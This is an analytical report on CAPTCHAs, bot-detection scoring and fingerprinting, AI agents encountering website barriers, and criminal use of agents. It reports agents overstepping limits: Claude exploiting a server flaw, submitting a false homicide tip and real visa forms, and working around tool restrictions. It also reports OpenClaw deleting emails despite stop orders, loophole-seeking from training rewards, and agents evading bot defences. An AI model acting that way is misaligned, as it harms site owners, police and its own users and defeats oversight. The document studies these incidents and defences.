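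### What the researchers advise

Wang and colleagues recommend puzzles that ask for a precise position in a picture instead of a choice among tiles. They also suggest adding counting or simple sums, and combining several difficulties in one puzzle. Wu and colleagues also recommend puzzles that mix vision, reasoning and interaction. They suggest checking how the visitor moves, and giving each session its own context so that nobody can prepare answers in advance.

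Some of this advice may already be out of date, because precise positioning is no longer beyond the best models. Six months after Wang and colleagues published theirs, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 98 percent of HLL's slider and jigsaw puzzles, which require precise positioning, on clean pages. It also solved 96.5 percent of the puzzles that required selecting objects in a photograph in a set order. HLL's puzzles differ from those Wang and colleagues used, however, and the model still had trouble with the harder versions.

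Other designers use images that people and models perceive differently. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported in *IllusionCAPTCHA* that visual illusions always fooled the models they tested, while 86.95 percent of people passed on the first attempt. *DualMirage* (2026) proposes using outlines that people see even though they aren't drawn, and *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes puzzles that rely on motion.

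It is uncertain whether such differences will last. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) compared people with models on pictures that contain hidden figures. On one family of pictures, people scored 68.57 percent and the best model 47.35 percent. On another, the model scored 88.24 percent and people 71.43 percent. People had a larger lead on other families. A designer could therefore still choose puzzles that favour people, but would need to test each kind first.

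Wang and colleagues advise operators to keep testing their puzzles against current models, watch solve rates and replace designs that stop working. This general advice will probably stay useful longer than more specific recommendations. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) similarly aims for varied defences that operators can produce at scale. This approach suits large CAPTCHA companies better than a small site that installed a puzzle years ago.

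In HLL, checking actions as well as answers produced the largest drop for the best model. But the result comes from a simulator. Before relying on this check, an operator would need to know how often it rejects real people.

### What harder puzzles cost people

Almost every recommendation above makes puzzles harder for some people too. United Nations University notes that people with tremors, paralysis or limited dexterity can't reliably click small tiles or drag sliders, and that time limits make this worse. A check on mouse movements could also reject them when their answer is right, because their movements may not fit the expected pattern.

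Cluttered pictures and combined tasks create different barriers for CAPTCHA users. According to United Nations University, ambiguous instructions and pattern-matching under pressure can overwhelm people with dyslexia, ADHD or autism, who may not know whether the corner of a traffic light counts. Older people may find the puzzles harder as their eyesight and fine motor control decline.

Blind users can't use CAPTCHAs based on illusions or moving images, so they depend on an alternative such as sound. United Nations University reports that an audio CAPTCHA takes an average of 28.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for a visual one, and that as many as half of users give up on the audio version. These numbers probably date from around 2010, so they are a poor guide to current designs. The university also cites an estimate from GeeTest, a company that sells CAPTCHAs, that at least 15 percent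 of website users fail because of inaccessible CAPTCHAs.

Even people without a disability often fail puzzles that are hard enough to stop a model. In GestaltBench, people got about three in ten wrong on each of the two families described above. If a site gave 1,000 people and 1,000 bots one attempt each at the family on which people did better, it would turn away about 314 people and admit about 474 bots. Allowing a second attempt would admit more of both.

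Site operators can reduce the burden on human visitors by showing puzzles only to suspicious visitors or by using checks without puzzles. The first option doesn't help disabled visitors whom a site mistakes for bots, because the mistake makes them more likely to get a puzzle.

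## How websites detect agents without a puzzle

Many websites use a risk score to decide whether to admit, challenge or refuse a visitor, so a visitor may never see a puzzle. In an experiment in early 2026, two of six AI agents got past every defence they faced, yet all six differed measurably from the human visitors. A site that acts on such differences will also turn away some real customers, and it has to collect data about all its customers.

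### From signals to a score

A site first sees a visitor's IP address and can look up whether it belongs to a home connection, an office or a data centre. The visitor's software then opens an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the site can often tell what type of software it is. The request that follows gives a browser name and version, which a bot can easily falsify.

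Once the page loads, its code can read the screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and dozens of other traits. These make up most of the browser fingerprint. Behavioural signals come last, after the visitor starts to type, scroll or move the pointer. HUMAN Security advises against relying on any single signal, since agents vary how they present themselves from one session to the next.

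Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose 2 percent of a site's visits are abusive, so the odds that a given visit is abusive are 1 to 49. If the visit has a trait that is ten times as common among abusive visits as among legitimate ones, the odds rise to 10 to 49, or about 17 percent. A second trait, 20 times as common among abusive visits, raises them to 200 to 49, or about 80 percent. This calculation assumes that the traits are independent. If both appear because the browser runs in a data centre, the second raises the odds much less.

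Commercial systems usually learn from past traffic how much weight to give each signal. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model for most of its decisions, alongside fixed rules that compare each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints. In Cloudflare's *Glossary*, a score of 1 to 29 means "likely automated" and 30 to 99 means "likely human". A match with a fixed rule normally produces a score of 1, but Cloudflare sometimes assigns 29 while it is assessing a new pattern. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visits from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating lower risk and a default acceptance threshold of 0.5.

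The operator decides what happens at each score. A shop using Cloudflare's scale might admit everyone above 50, give a CAPTCHA to visitors between 10 and 50, and refuse the rest. It might also be stricter on the login page than on product pages. The CAPTCHA limits the harm from mistakes, because a person mistakenly given a score in that range can still get in by solving it.

Score-based checks are now common. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for code from four bot-defence services. They found it on 35,786, about one in ten, and two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of protected sites is higher, since many sites put these checks only on login or checkout pages.

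A score from the start of a visit can go out of date. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026) describes a similar weakness in CAPTCHAs, which test visitors once, after which the site trusts whatever they do. Precursor, which Cloudflare released in July 2026, collects data on behaviour throughout the session. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), it keeps updating the score and can re-examine a visitor who has already passed a challenge. The technology news site IT Brief UK adds that this makes it harder for an agent to escape a bad score by starting a new request. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues that imitating a person over many pages also costs bot developers more than passing one test.

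### An experiment with ten websites

Fayolle and colleagues built ten nearly identical websites to test such defences against AI agents. One had no defence, seven had one each, and two combined several. The defences included a robots.txt file, a filter on the names that bots declare, a CAPTCHA, proof-of-work, and hidden checks from Google and Cloudflare.

Each site showed a clock and a short form. To succeed, a visitor had to get past the defence and submit the form with a code that changed on every visit. This proved that the visitor had used the live page instead of a stored copy.

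In January and February 2026, the researchers sent 12 tools to the sites: three simple scrapers, three programs that run scripted browsers, and six AI agents, among them ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Some agents ran on the researchers' laptops and others on cloud computers. The researchers also made 40 visits by hand. Of the 1,449 visits, 1,383 left enough data to analyse. Cloudflare had blocked most of the others before they reached the researchers' servers, so the analysis slightly underrepresents the visits that were easiest to detect.

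Two of the six agents passed every defence, including both combinations, with at least one choice of model and settings. One of them failed the CAPTCHA when it used a different model. Robots.txt and the name filter stopped no agents and only one scraper, which obeys robots.txt by default. Scripted browsers passed several defences but failed when a challenge appeared.

Both combinations of defences stopped every scraper and scripted browser, but the one that included a CAPTCHA stopped only 12 of the 16 agent set-ups, and the other stopped only six. These numbers may overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers also counted a visit as blocked if the agent declined to attempt the CAPTCHA. Fayolle and colleagues point out that stacking several challenges would also make a site more annoying for people to use.

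Some agents have a stealth feature meant to make them look like an ordinary browser, but it often made them look less like one. With the feature on, two agents failed a hidden scoring check that they had passed without it. Results against the other defences were mixed.

Stealth features can backfire because they change some of a browser's traits but not others, and a site can detect the mismatch. For example, one agent's browser gave an old version number in its requests, while code in the page could read the real one. Another agent's stealth mode used IP addresses that were mostly known for abuse. A reputation service had flagged 98 percent of them, compared with 2 percent of those the agent used in its normal cloud mode.

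### How distinctive is a trait?

To find out which traits distinguished each tool, Fayolle and colleagues scored every value that a trait could take. For a value *v* of a trait *A* and a tool *t*, the score is

*V* = P(*A* = *v* | *t*) × [1 − P(*A* = *v* | other tools)]

The first factor is the rate at which the tool shows the value, and the second is one minus the rate for the other tools. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the score.

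| Value | Agent's visits with it | Other tools' visits with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual screen size | 90% | 5% | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Browser language set to English | 100% | 80% | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| A rare font | 10% | 0% | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The language setting scores low because nearly everyone has it, and the font scores low because the agent seldom has it. The screen size got the maximum score of 1 because, in the experiment, ChatGPT Agent always reported 1,280 by 960 pixels and no other tool ever did.

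The researchers also rated each trait as a whole by adding up the scores of its values. Because the agent's percentages for those values sum to 100, the total equals 1 − Σ P(*v* | *t*) × P(*v* | other tools), which is the chance that a randomly chosen visit by the agent and a randomly chosen visit by another tool will differ in that trait. A high total doesn't guarantee that the trait is useful. For example, a number that changed at random on every visit would score 1, but a website couldn't use it to recognise the agent the next day.

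The list of encryption methods, for example, scored above 0.8 for every tool but was poor at identifying them on its own. The researchers tested this by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to label each visit as coming from a particular tool or from a person. They left out the simple scrapers, held back a fifth of the visits for testing, and averaged ten runs.

| Information given to the classifier | Visits identified correctly |
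|---|---|
| Encryption methods | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| Everything | 99.3% |

Agents on the researchers' laptops often sent the same list of encryption methods as the researchers' own browsers, and they used the same internet connection, so only the browser fingerprint told the agents and browsers apart well. Cloud agents were easier to recognise because each tended to run on its own standard type of computer.

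The classifier had an easier task than the defences that let agents through, because it was trained on labelled visits by the same tools, in the same versions and on the same computers. A real site encounters agents it has never seen, and their makers keep changing them. Several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study.

### The trouble with 40 human visits

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers made all 40 human visits themselves, using Chrome or Firefox on two Linux laptops. Most customers of an ordinary shop would use phones, Windows computers or Macs.

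Using the same laptops for people and agents did have one advantage, because the remaining differences between their visits must have come from the software. With cloud agents, part of the difference came from the hardware. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and the laptops reported eight, but a site can't treat every visitor without eight cores as a bot.

The trait score also gives human visits very little weight. Suppose a value appears in all 100 of an agent's visits and all 40 human visits, but in no other tool's visits. If the calculation pools all 1,283 visits not made by the agent, the second factor is 1 − 40/1,283, and the value scores about 0.97. The value would look excellent for detecting the agent, even though it couldn't distinguish the agent from any person in the study.

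Forty visits are also too few to measure a low false-positive rate. Even if the classifier had never mistaken a person for a bot in 40 independent visits, the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the visits came from only two computers. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

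### Adding behaviour

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader sample of people and recorded how visitors behaved. The researchers asked 56 students to use their own computers to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. Seven AI agents did the same tasks. The researchers collected 1,000 visits from each agent and 546 from the students.

A classifier that used only browser traits had an F1 score of 0.82, partly because three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a visitor or names the wrong one. With behaviour alone, the classifier scored above 0.99. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than agents, and they scrolled and used the pointer differently.

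Behaviour was less reliable on unfamiliar pages. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. A website operator could avoid some of this loss by training the classifier on its own pages, but would need new examples whenever those pages changed a lot.

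Behavioural data also takes time to collect. Accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes with behaviour alone and after about one minute with both kinds of information. A bot that reads a single page and leaves produces very little behaviour to analyse.

The same study tested Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. This result is weak evidence about the company's paid service, which has additional ways of detecting bots. The study also came out before Precursor did, and the agents weren't trying to hide. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect that future agents may behave more like people, which would make behaviour a weaker signal.

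Commercial systems vary widely in how many bots they catch, according to a test by Roundtable, a company that sells one of them. In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, Roundtable tested five systems with 150 automated sessions each. The systems detected between 33 and 87 percent of the sessions, and those that used behaviour as well as device traits did better than those that relied mainly on device traits.

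That agrees with the FP-Agent results, but the test is small and Roundtable has a commercial interest in the outcome. Only a third of the sessions came from what Roundtable classed as AI agents, and the published rates combine them with simpler bots. The test also had no human visitors, as Roundtable acknowledges, so a system that flagged every visitor would have scored 100 percent.

Even with better measurement, hidden checks have to trust signals that ordinary users can supply, and Ousat and colleagues found that abusers can supply such signals too.

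### Why a good check blocks so many innocent visitors

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, of which 2 percent are abusive. It uses a check that catches 95 percent of the abusive visits and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive visits | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Legitimate visits | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All visits | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

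Of the 28,800 blocked visits, 9,800 (34 percent) are legitimate. The share is this high even though the check rarely makes mistakes, because legitimate visits outnumber abusive ones 49 to 1.

The proportion of blocked visits that are legitimate depends heavily on how much abuse there is. If only 0.2 percent of visits were abusive, the same check would block 1,900 abusive visits and 9,980 legitimate ones, so 84 percent of blocked visits would be legitimate. During an attack that raised the abusive share to 20 percent, that figure would fall to about 4 percent. It can therefore make sense for a site to set a strict threshold during an attack and relax it afterwards.

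Vendors publish false-positive rates much lower than 1 percent. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* gives 0.2 percent for the company's own product. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, the site would block 1,960 legitimate visits, about 9 percent of all blocked visits.

DataDome publishes a rate of under 0.01 percent, according to the technology research firm AIMultiple, which explains it as fewer than one person seeing a challenge "per 10,000 served". If the 10,000 are legitimate visits, the site would block fewer than 98 such visits. If they are challenges, the rate is the share of challenged visitors who are people, and the comparable number in the table is 34 percent, not 1 percent.

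A site can't easily check such figures itself, because a customer it blocks by mistake may go elsewhere, and the site will then have recorded that customer as a blocked bot.

The site could challenge suspicious visitors instead of blocking them. If people solve 93 percent of the puzzles, about the rate in one of the CAPTCHA benchmarks, the number of legitimate visits that fail at the first attempt falls from 9,800 to about 690. But if all the abusive visits come from agents that solve 40 percent of them, 7,600 of the 19,000 abusive visits that the check caught will get in, and if the agents solve 90 percent, 17,100 will.

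A small error rate matters more when a company protects a large part of the web. Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet* (2026) reports that the company serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. If 1 percent of those went to people by mistake, that would be 76 million a day, though some challenges require little or nothing of the visitor.

These errors can also fall on the same people again and again, such as those with an unusual browser or an accessibility aid.

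The calculation also assumes that the check is designed to detect abuse. The classifiers in the two academic studies were designed to detect automation, which is easier to define but includes customers' own shopping agents.

### What the checks collect about people

To find the 20,000 abusive visits, the site in this example also has to examine the 980,000 legitimate ones. Fayolle and colleagues collected data from each browser, including its languages, fonts, memory, battery state, keyboard layout, and the permissions its user had granted. Each item reveals little by itself, but together they can come close to identifying a single browser.

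Companies also use fingerprints to track people around the web. Deleting cookies doesn't prevent this, because the site can measure the browser again without relying on anything stored on the visitor's device.

The 56 students in the FP-Agent study produced 57 different browser fingerprints. This doesn't mean that each student had a unique one, since the most common fingerprint accounted for an eighth of the total and some students must have produced more than one. A site that recorded these fingerprints could still have told many of the students apart without knowing their names. The researchers scrambled the students' IP addresses before storing them so that nobody could link the data to individuals.

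Watching a whole session also creates a record of how people behave. According to IT Brief UK, Cloudflare says that Precursor stores general patterns, not what people type, and that its keyboard monitoring covers only things like timing and rhythm. That keeps passwords and messages out of the data, but typing rhythm can itself help to identify a person. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria took their typing measures from research on identifying people by how they type.

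Cloudflare counted 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, its term for the domains it manages. A company that runs the same check on so many sites could in principle recognise a browser as it moves between them.

Some browsers and add-ons protect privacy by disguising a few traits or blocking the code that reads them. This probably makes their users look more suspicious, for the same reason that stealth features made agents look more suspicious. Those users may then face more challenges than people who let the site collect everything.

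## What ordinary users' agents do when a site blocks them

People send AI agents to websites to buy train tickets or compare prices, and the agents run into the same barriers as bots run by thieves. Some agents stop or ask the user for help. Others try to solve the site's anti-bot puzzle or look for a way around it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude working around restrictions on real websites.

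### Why agents run into barriers

An agent that shops or books for someone has to use the pages that sites guard most closely. It may need to log in, reserve a seat that ticket resellers' bots also target, and pay. Sites defend these pages against fraud and hoarding, but many of the defences react to automation, so a customer's agent can trigger them too.

Research tasks are more likely to trigger a rate limit. Someone comparing 30 hotels might look closely at four, while an agent can open all 30 pages within a few minutes.

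Disabled users may gain the most from agents. An agent can find the right button on a cluttered page for a blind customer, or fill in a long form for someone who can't type easily. But if the site flags the visit as automated and shows a visual puzzle, the user may be unable to take over and solve it.

Testing one's own site causes the least conflict. A company might ask an agent to go through its sign-up page each night to check that the page still works. The company owns the site and controls the agent, so it can turn off its anti-bot controls for the test.

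Some personal agents do many of these jobs. The best known is OpenClaw, a free open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people used it to organise their schedules and post to their own websites. OpenClaw can also read email, scrape websites and spend its user's money. Because it can work inside its user's accounts, it encounters access controls as well as anti-bot controls.

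### Whose permission counts

Suppose a customer asks an agent to download a year of receipts from her account at an online shop. She gives the agent her password, but the shop's terms forbid automated access and its login page blocks the agent. The agent has the customer's permission to log in, but not the shop's.

The customer can argue that she is entitled to see her own receipts and that the agent is only a tool for getting them, like a browser. A blog post, *Big Tech vs. OpenClaw*, makes this case for agents in general, describing OpenClaw as "using the site the way a human would". It adds that only well-funded companies used to be able to automate this kind of work effectively, but now any investor with a spare small computer can have an agent look for promising start-ups.

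The shop can reply that her permission covers her account but not its servers. It also can't easily confirm that she gave permission, because a thief's agent with a stolen password would look much the same. Cloudflare bases the site's case on authenticity instead of automation, arguing that site owners need to be able to stop abuse "no matter who it's coming from".

Both arguments depend on what the agent does after it gets in. The customer's case is strong when the agent fetches her own receipts, which concern nobody else, and fetching them puts little load on the shop's site. Her case is much weaker in the blog post's example, where an agent logs in to LinkedIn or Facebook and extracts whatever its user needs. Much of that information is about other people, who may have agreed to let the user read their profiles but not to let a program collect them. The shop's case is weaker if it blocks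 agents mainly to stop customers from comparing prices.

The blog post also argues that sites will fail to keep agents out in practice, because OpenClaw looks like a slow, methodical person and stricter CAPTCHAs would drive real users away. The CAPTCHA point is more convincing, since the classifier in the FP-Agent study could usually distinguish agents from people by their behaviour.

Amazon has taken a version of this dispute to court, in a case against Perplexity over its shopping agent.

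### Four responses at a barrier

An agent that meets a barrier has four broad options.

| Response | Result for the user | Result for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The task remains unfinished | The barrier holds, though the site may lose a sale |
| Hand back to the user | The user passes the check and the agent carries on | A person has passed the check, but a program makes the rest of the visit |
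| Proceed through the check | The agent may finish without help | The check no longer separates people from programs |
| Look for another route | The agent may finish in a way the user didn't expect | The site may not notice that its barrier failed |

Stopping is the safest choice for the site, but if agents stopped at every barrier, few people would use them for shopping.

A common compromise is for the agent to hand control back to the user. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. This keeps a person involved in the most sensitive steps, which is enough for site operators who want a human to confirm a purchase. It doesn't satisfy operators who want no automated visits, since the agent resumes as soon as the person has finished. It also does little for a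 blind user who relies on the agent because she can't solve the CAPTCHA herself.

Whether it is acceptable for an agent to proceed depends on the kind of barrier. A password shows that the visitor may use an account, which can still be true when an agent types it at the owner's request. But an agent that ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot" is making a false statement, even if its user has no bad intentions.

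Looking for another route is often harmless. If one shop blocks an agent, trying a second shop is what a person would do. It becomes a problem when the agent uses the other route to get what the first site refused to give it.

Users may also welcome this kind of initiative. *Agents Unleashed* describes an OpenClaw user who said his agent had registered a phone number on its own, waited until morning and called him. Developers may find it hard to train this tendency out of an agent, because much of an agent's value lies in finding another way to finish the job when the first attempt fails.

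There is little evidence on which response agents choose. In the experiment with ten websites, robots.txt stopped no agents, but the CAPTCHA results don't separate refusals from failed attempts. In Anthropic's September transcript, an agent ran out of time on a CAPTCHA without refusing or handing the task back to the user.

In 2025, Cloudflare tested Perplexity, which fetches web pages to answer questions, and found that it could still answer questions about sites that had blocked its crawlers. Perplexity disputed this account, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. The test is also weak evidence about shopping agents, because a program that fetches pages may behave differently from an agent that clicks and types.

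### The OpenClaw scraping dispute

Soon after OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, WIRED reported that some users were giving it scraping software that could get past anti-bot defences, including Cloudflare's. The software had been public for more than a year, but many people now had agents that needed data from the web and could operate such software for them.

It isn't clear how common this was. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco*, a security company's blog post, mentions only "some OpenClaw users". Scraping add-ons were among the most popular in OpenClaw's public directory, but many people scrape without evading anything.

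The users who shared these methods included researchers, data journalists and software developers. Some of them consider strict bot-blocking overreach because it stops legitimate projects along with abusive ones. Their objection has some merit for public pages. For example, a journalist checking whether a landlord's listings break the law may have a good reason to collect them but little chance of getting the landlord's consent.

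Cloudflare has responded to AI scraping with a service that shows site owners which AI crawlers visit their sites and lets them block those crawlers or charge for access. The service has been generally available since August 2025. It works on crawlers that identify themselves. When software disguises a bot as a person, the owner can't refuse it, charge it or complain to it, because it looks like a customer.

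That makes the disguise harder to defend than the scraping. A researcher could believe that public pages should be open to programs and still identify their own program truthfully. Many sites would block it, which is the practical reason for the disguise, but the owners would at least know what was happening.

SecureMac points out that platforms often respond to evasion with stronger restrictions, which can get normal users' IP addresses blocked. Sites were already testing visitors more often before OpenClaw existed. Cloudflare issued 2.14 billion challenges a day in 2023, 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025, and it links the rise to bot attacks and the greater investment in security that followed. More evasion by agents would probably increase the number of challenges further.

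### What Claude did on real websites

In the OpenClaw dispute, people chose to install software that gets past defences, whereas in the cases Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026, nobody had asked the model to get past any.

Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, explains how Anthropic found the four unintended behaviours. In July, the company had disclosed more serious incidents, in which a partner's configuration error gave Claude access to the real internet during cybersecurity tests and Claude entered three organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its evaluations, which test what a model can do, starting with those that should have had no internet access and moving on to those that had it by design.

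The incidents in the second group were all milder than the most serious ones from the cybersecurity tests. The tasks included searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic sorts what Claude did into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages.

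Most of these were what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This corresponds to looking for another route in the table above.

The best-documented case involved no barrier. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, so it may have followed the letter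 of every rule while sending false evidence to a murder inquiry.

The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission. In a statement carried by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the department said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

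In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If those dates are right, the model submitted some of the forms after Anthropic had begun its review.

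The total number of incidents is hard to establish. Slashdot reports that Anthropic saw the form-submitting behaviour three times, but then lists two evaluations and the company's internal use. Three is probably the number of settings rather than incidents, since the visa forms alone would account for more than three.

The reported cases also don't show how often agents overstep. Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, which is how it catches rare behaviour, so a handful of incidents could come from a very large number of runs. Even a low rate could matter once agents are in wide use. An agent that overstepped in one task out of 10,000 would do so 100 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day.

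Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Park reports that, as far as the company knows, none of the cases involved customer data. But the review covered the company's own evaluations and was only beginning to cover its staff's use of Claude, so it gives little indication of how often customers' agents do the same.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were good enough. It also dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what its web tools can do. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, which told AI companies that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional".

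The company also built software to detect and block this kind of behaviour. According to Slashdot, the software blocked all of the reported cases when Anthropic tested it on them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would use incidents they had never seen.

Changing how models are trained may matter more in the long run. Models learn many skills by trial and error, with rewards for finishing a task. If a practice task contains a loophole, the model can earn the reward by using it and may later look for loopholes elsewhere. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing practice tasks that reward Claude for working around restrictions.

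Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which sites Claude could use and what it was allowed to do there might also have prevented some failures, according to Park. But the company adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A customer who asks for "the cheapest way to get this report" is unlikely to add that the agent mustn't get it without paying.

### Harm without a malicious user

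An agent can do damage even when its user is an expert who is trying to stop it. In late February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting large numbers of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it kept deleting them while she ordered it to stop by instant message.

Cases like these make it harder to follow the advice of Akamai, a security company, that sites should judge a visitor's intent. A site can detect only what the agent does. If the agent works around a block, the user may have asked for that or may know nothing about it. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes how criminals hijacked OpenClaw agents for scraping, so the user may even be a victim.

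An agent's attempt to get around a block could be a poor sign that its user means harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a site blocks 1,000 agents, 10 of which work for people who mean harm. All 10 look for a way around the block, and so do 3 percent of the other 990, or about 30 agents. If the site treats all 40 or so attempts as proof of bad intent and closes the accounts, about three-quarters of the accounts it closes will belong to users who meant no harm.

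The site still has good reason to stop all 40 attempts, because a false tip wastes an investigator's time whoever is responsible. But accusing a customer requires much more evidence than blocking an action. The evidence of intent is mostly in the instructions the user gave and the software the user installed, and the site usually has neither. A user who deliberately added evasion software could also claim that the agent had acted on its own, and the site might be unable to disprove this from its records.

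### What safeguards can do when an agent is open-source

Anthropic could find and respond to its incidents because it ran the models and kept the records. The developer of an open-source agent has neither advantage, because anyone can copy the program, change it and run it on their own computer without telling the developer.

Users can change many parts of an OpenClaw agent. *Agents Unleashed* explains that OpenClaw keeps the rules for an agent's behaviour in a text file that both the user and the agent can edit. Users can also install add-ons written by others and choose the language model. The two default models differ in how much control their makers retain.

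One default model is Anthropic's Claude Opus, which runs on a company's servers. The provider can train it to refuse certain requests, check what people ask it to do, and close the accounts of users who break the rules. These safeguards apply even if the user has rewritten the rest of the agent. But the provider may not know whether a site has permitted the visit, and Anthropic's own report shows that training doesn't always work.

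The other default is Meta's Llama 3.3, which people can download. If a user runs it at home, Meta receives none of the requests and can't suspend them. The model may still refuse some tasks because of how Meta trained it, but the user can retrain it or switch to a more compliant one.

An open-source developer controls the version that most people download first, and can, for example, set the agent to stop and ask the user at a CAPTCHA and to get the user's approval before submitting a form. These defaults won't stop anyone determined to evade a site's defences, but they could prevent many accidents because users who mean no harm have little reason to remove them.

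The operator of an add-on directory can remove evasion tools and malicious software, although people can still get them elsewhere. SecureMac advises treating every OpenClaw add-on like a download from an unknown developer.

Warnings are the weakest safeguard. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post by another security company, Bitsight, repeats one that reads "Most non-techies should not install this." OpenClaw was installed millions of times within days of becoming popular, and inexperienced users were among those who left their credentials exposed.

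## What agents change for scraping, account theft and fraud

Criminals used scripts to scrape websites, test stolen passwords, open fake accounts and buy up tickets long before AI agents existed. Scripts are still cheaper for most of this work because it repeats the same few actions many times. Agents help more with work that differs from one website or victim to the next. The cases that AI companies and police published in 2025 and 2026 largely fit this pattern, and few involve an agent operating a browser.

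### What each success costs

Most attempts at this kind of abuse fail, so the price of one attempt matters less to an attacker than the price of one success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a thief is testing stolen passwords. In this invented example, a script costs $0.002 per attempt and gets into 0.1 percent of accounts, so each success costs $2. An agent costs $0.05 per attempt because a model has to run at every step. It gets past some checks that stop the script and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time, but each success costs $25.

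The thief also has a limited number of stolen passwords to test. With a list of one million, the script finds 1,000 working accounts for $2,000 and the agent finds 2,000 for $50,000. The agent's extra 1,000 accounts cost another $48,000, or $48 each, so using the agent makes sense only if an account is worth more than $48 to the thief.

The result is different when the agent replaces a person. After the script has found 1,000 working accounts, somebody has to work out which are worth anything. A script with fixed instructions would do this badly because accounts differ. A person who spent six minutes on each account at $20 an hour would cost $2,000, while an agent that did it for $0.20 per account would cost $200.

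Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs but leaves the possible payoff about the same, so attackers can profit from targets that previously weren't worth the effort. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Puzzle-solving was already for sale

CAPTCHA-solving services use people, software or both to solve puzzles for a fee, so anyone willing to pay could get past a CAPTCHA long before agents could solve one. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a price of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, or $5 to $20 per thousand.

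In the password example, a puzzle-solving fee of 1 cent per attempt would raise the script's cost per success from $2 to $12, and a fee of 2 cents would raise it to $22. The agent might solve the puzzles itself at no extra cost, but it would still cost $25 per success. Avoiding the fee saves the user less than the agent costs to run.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor that stole access to several companies' AI models and used AI agents to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. In 2026, this actor still used bots and commercial puzzle-solving services to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The services may have been cheaper than AI agents, or the actor may just have seen no reason to replace software that worked.

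Agents make more difference to people who would never have used a solving service. Someone who asks a shopping agent to buy shoes doesn't have to find a solving service, pay for it or connect it to anything.

### Where the evidence comes from

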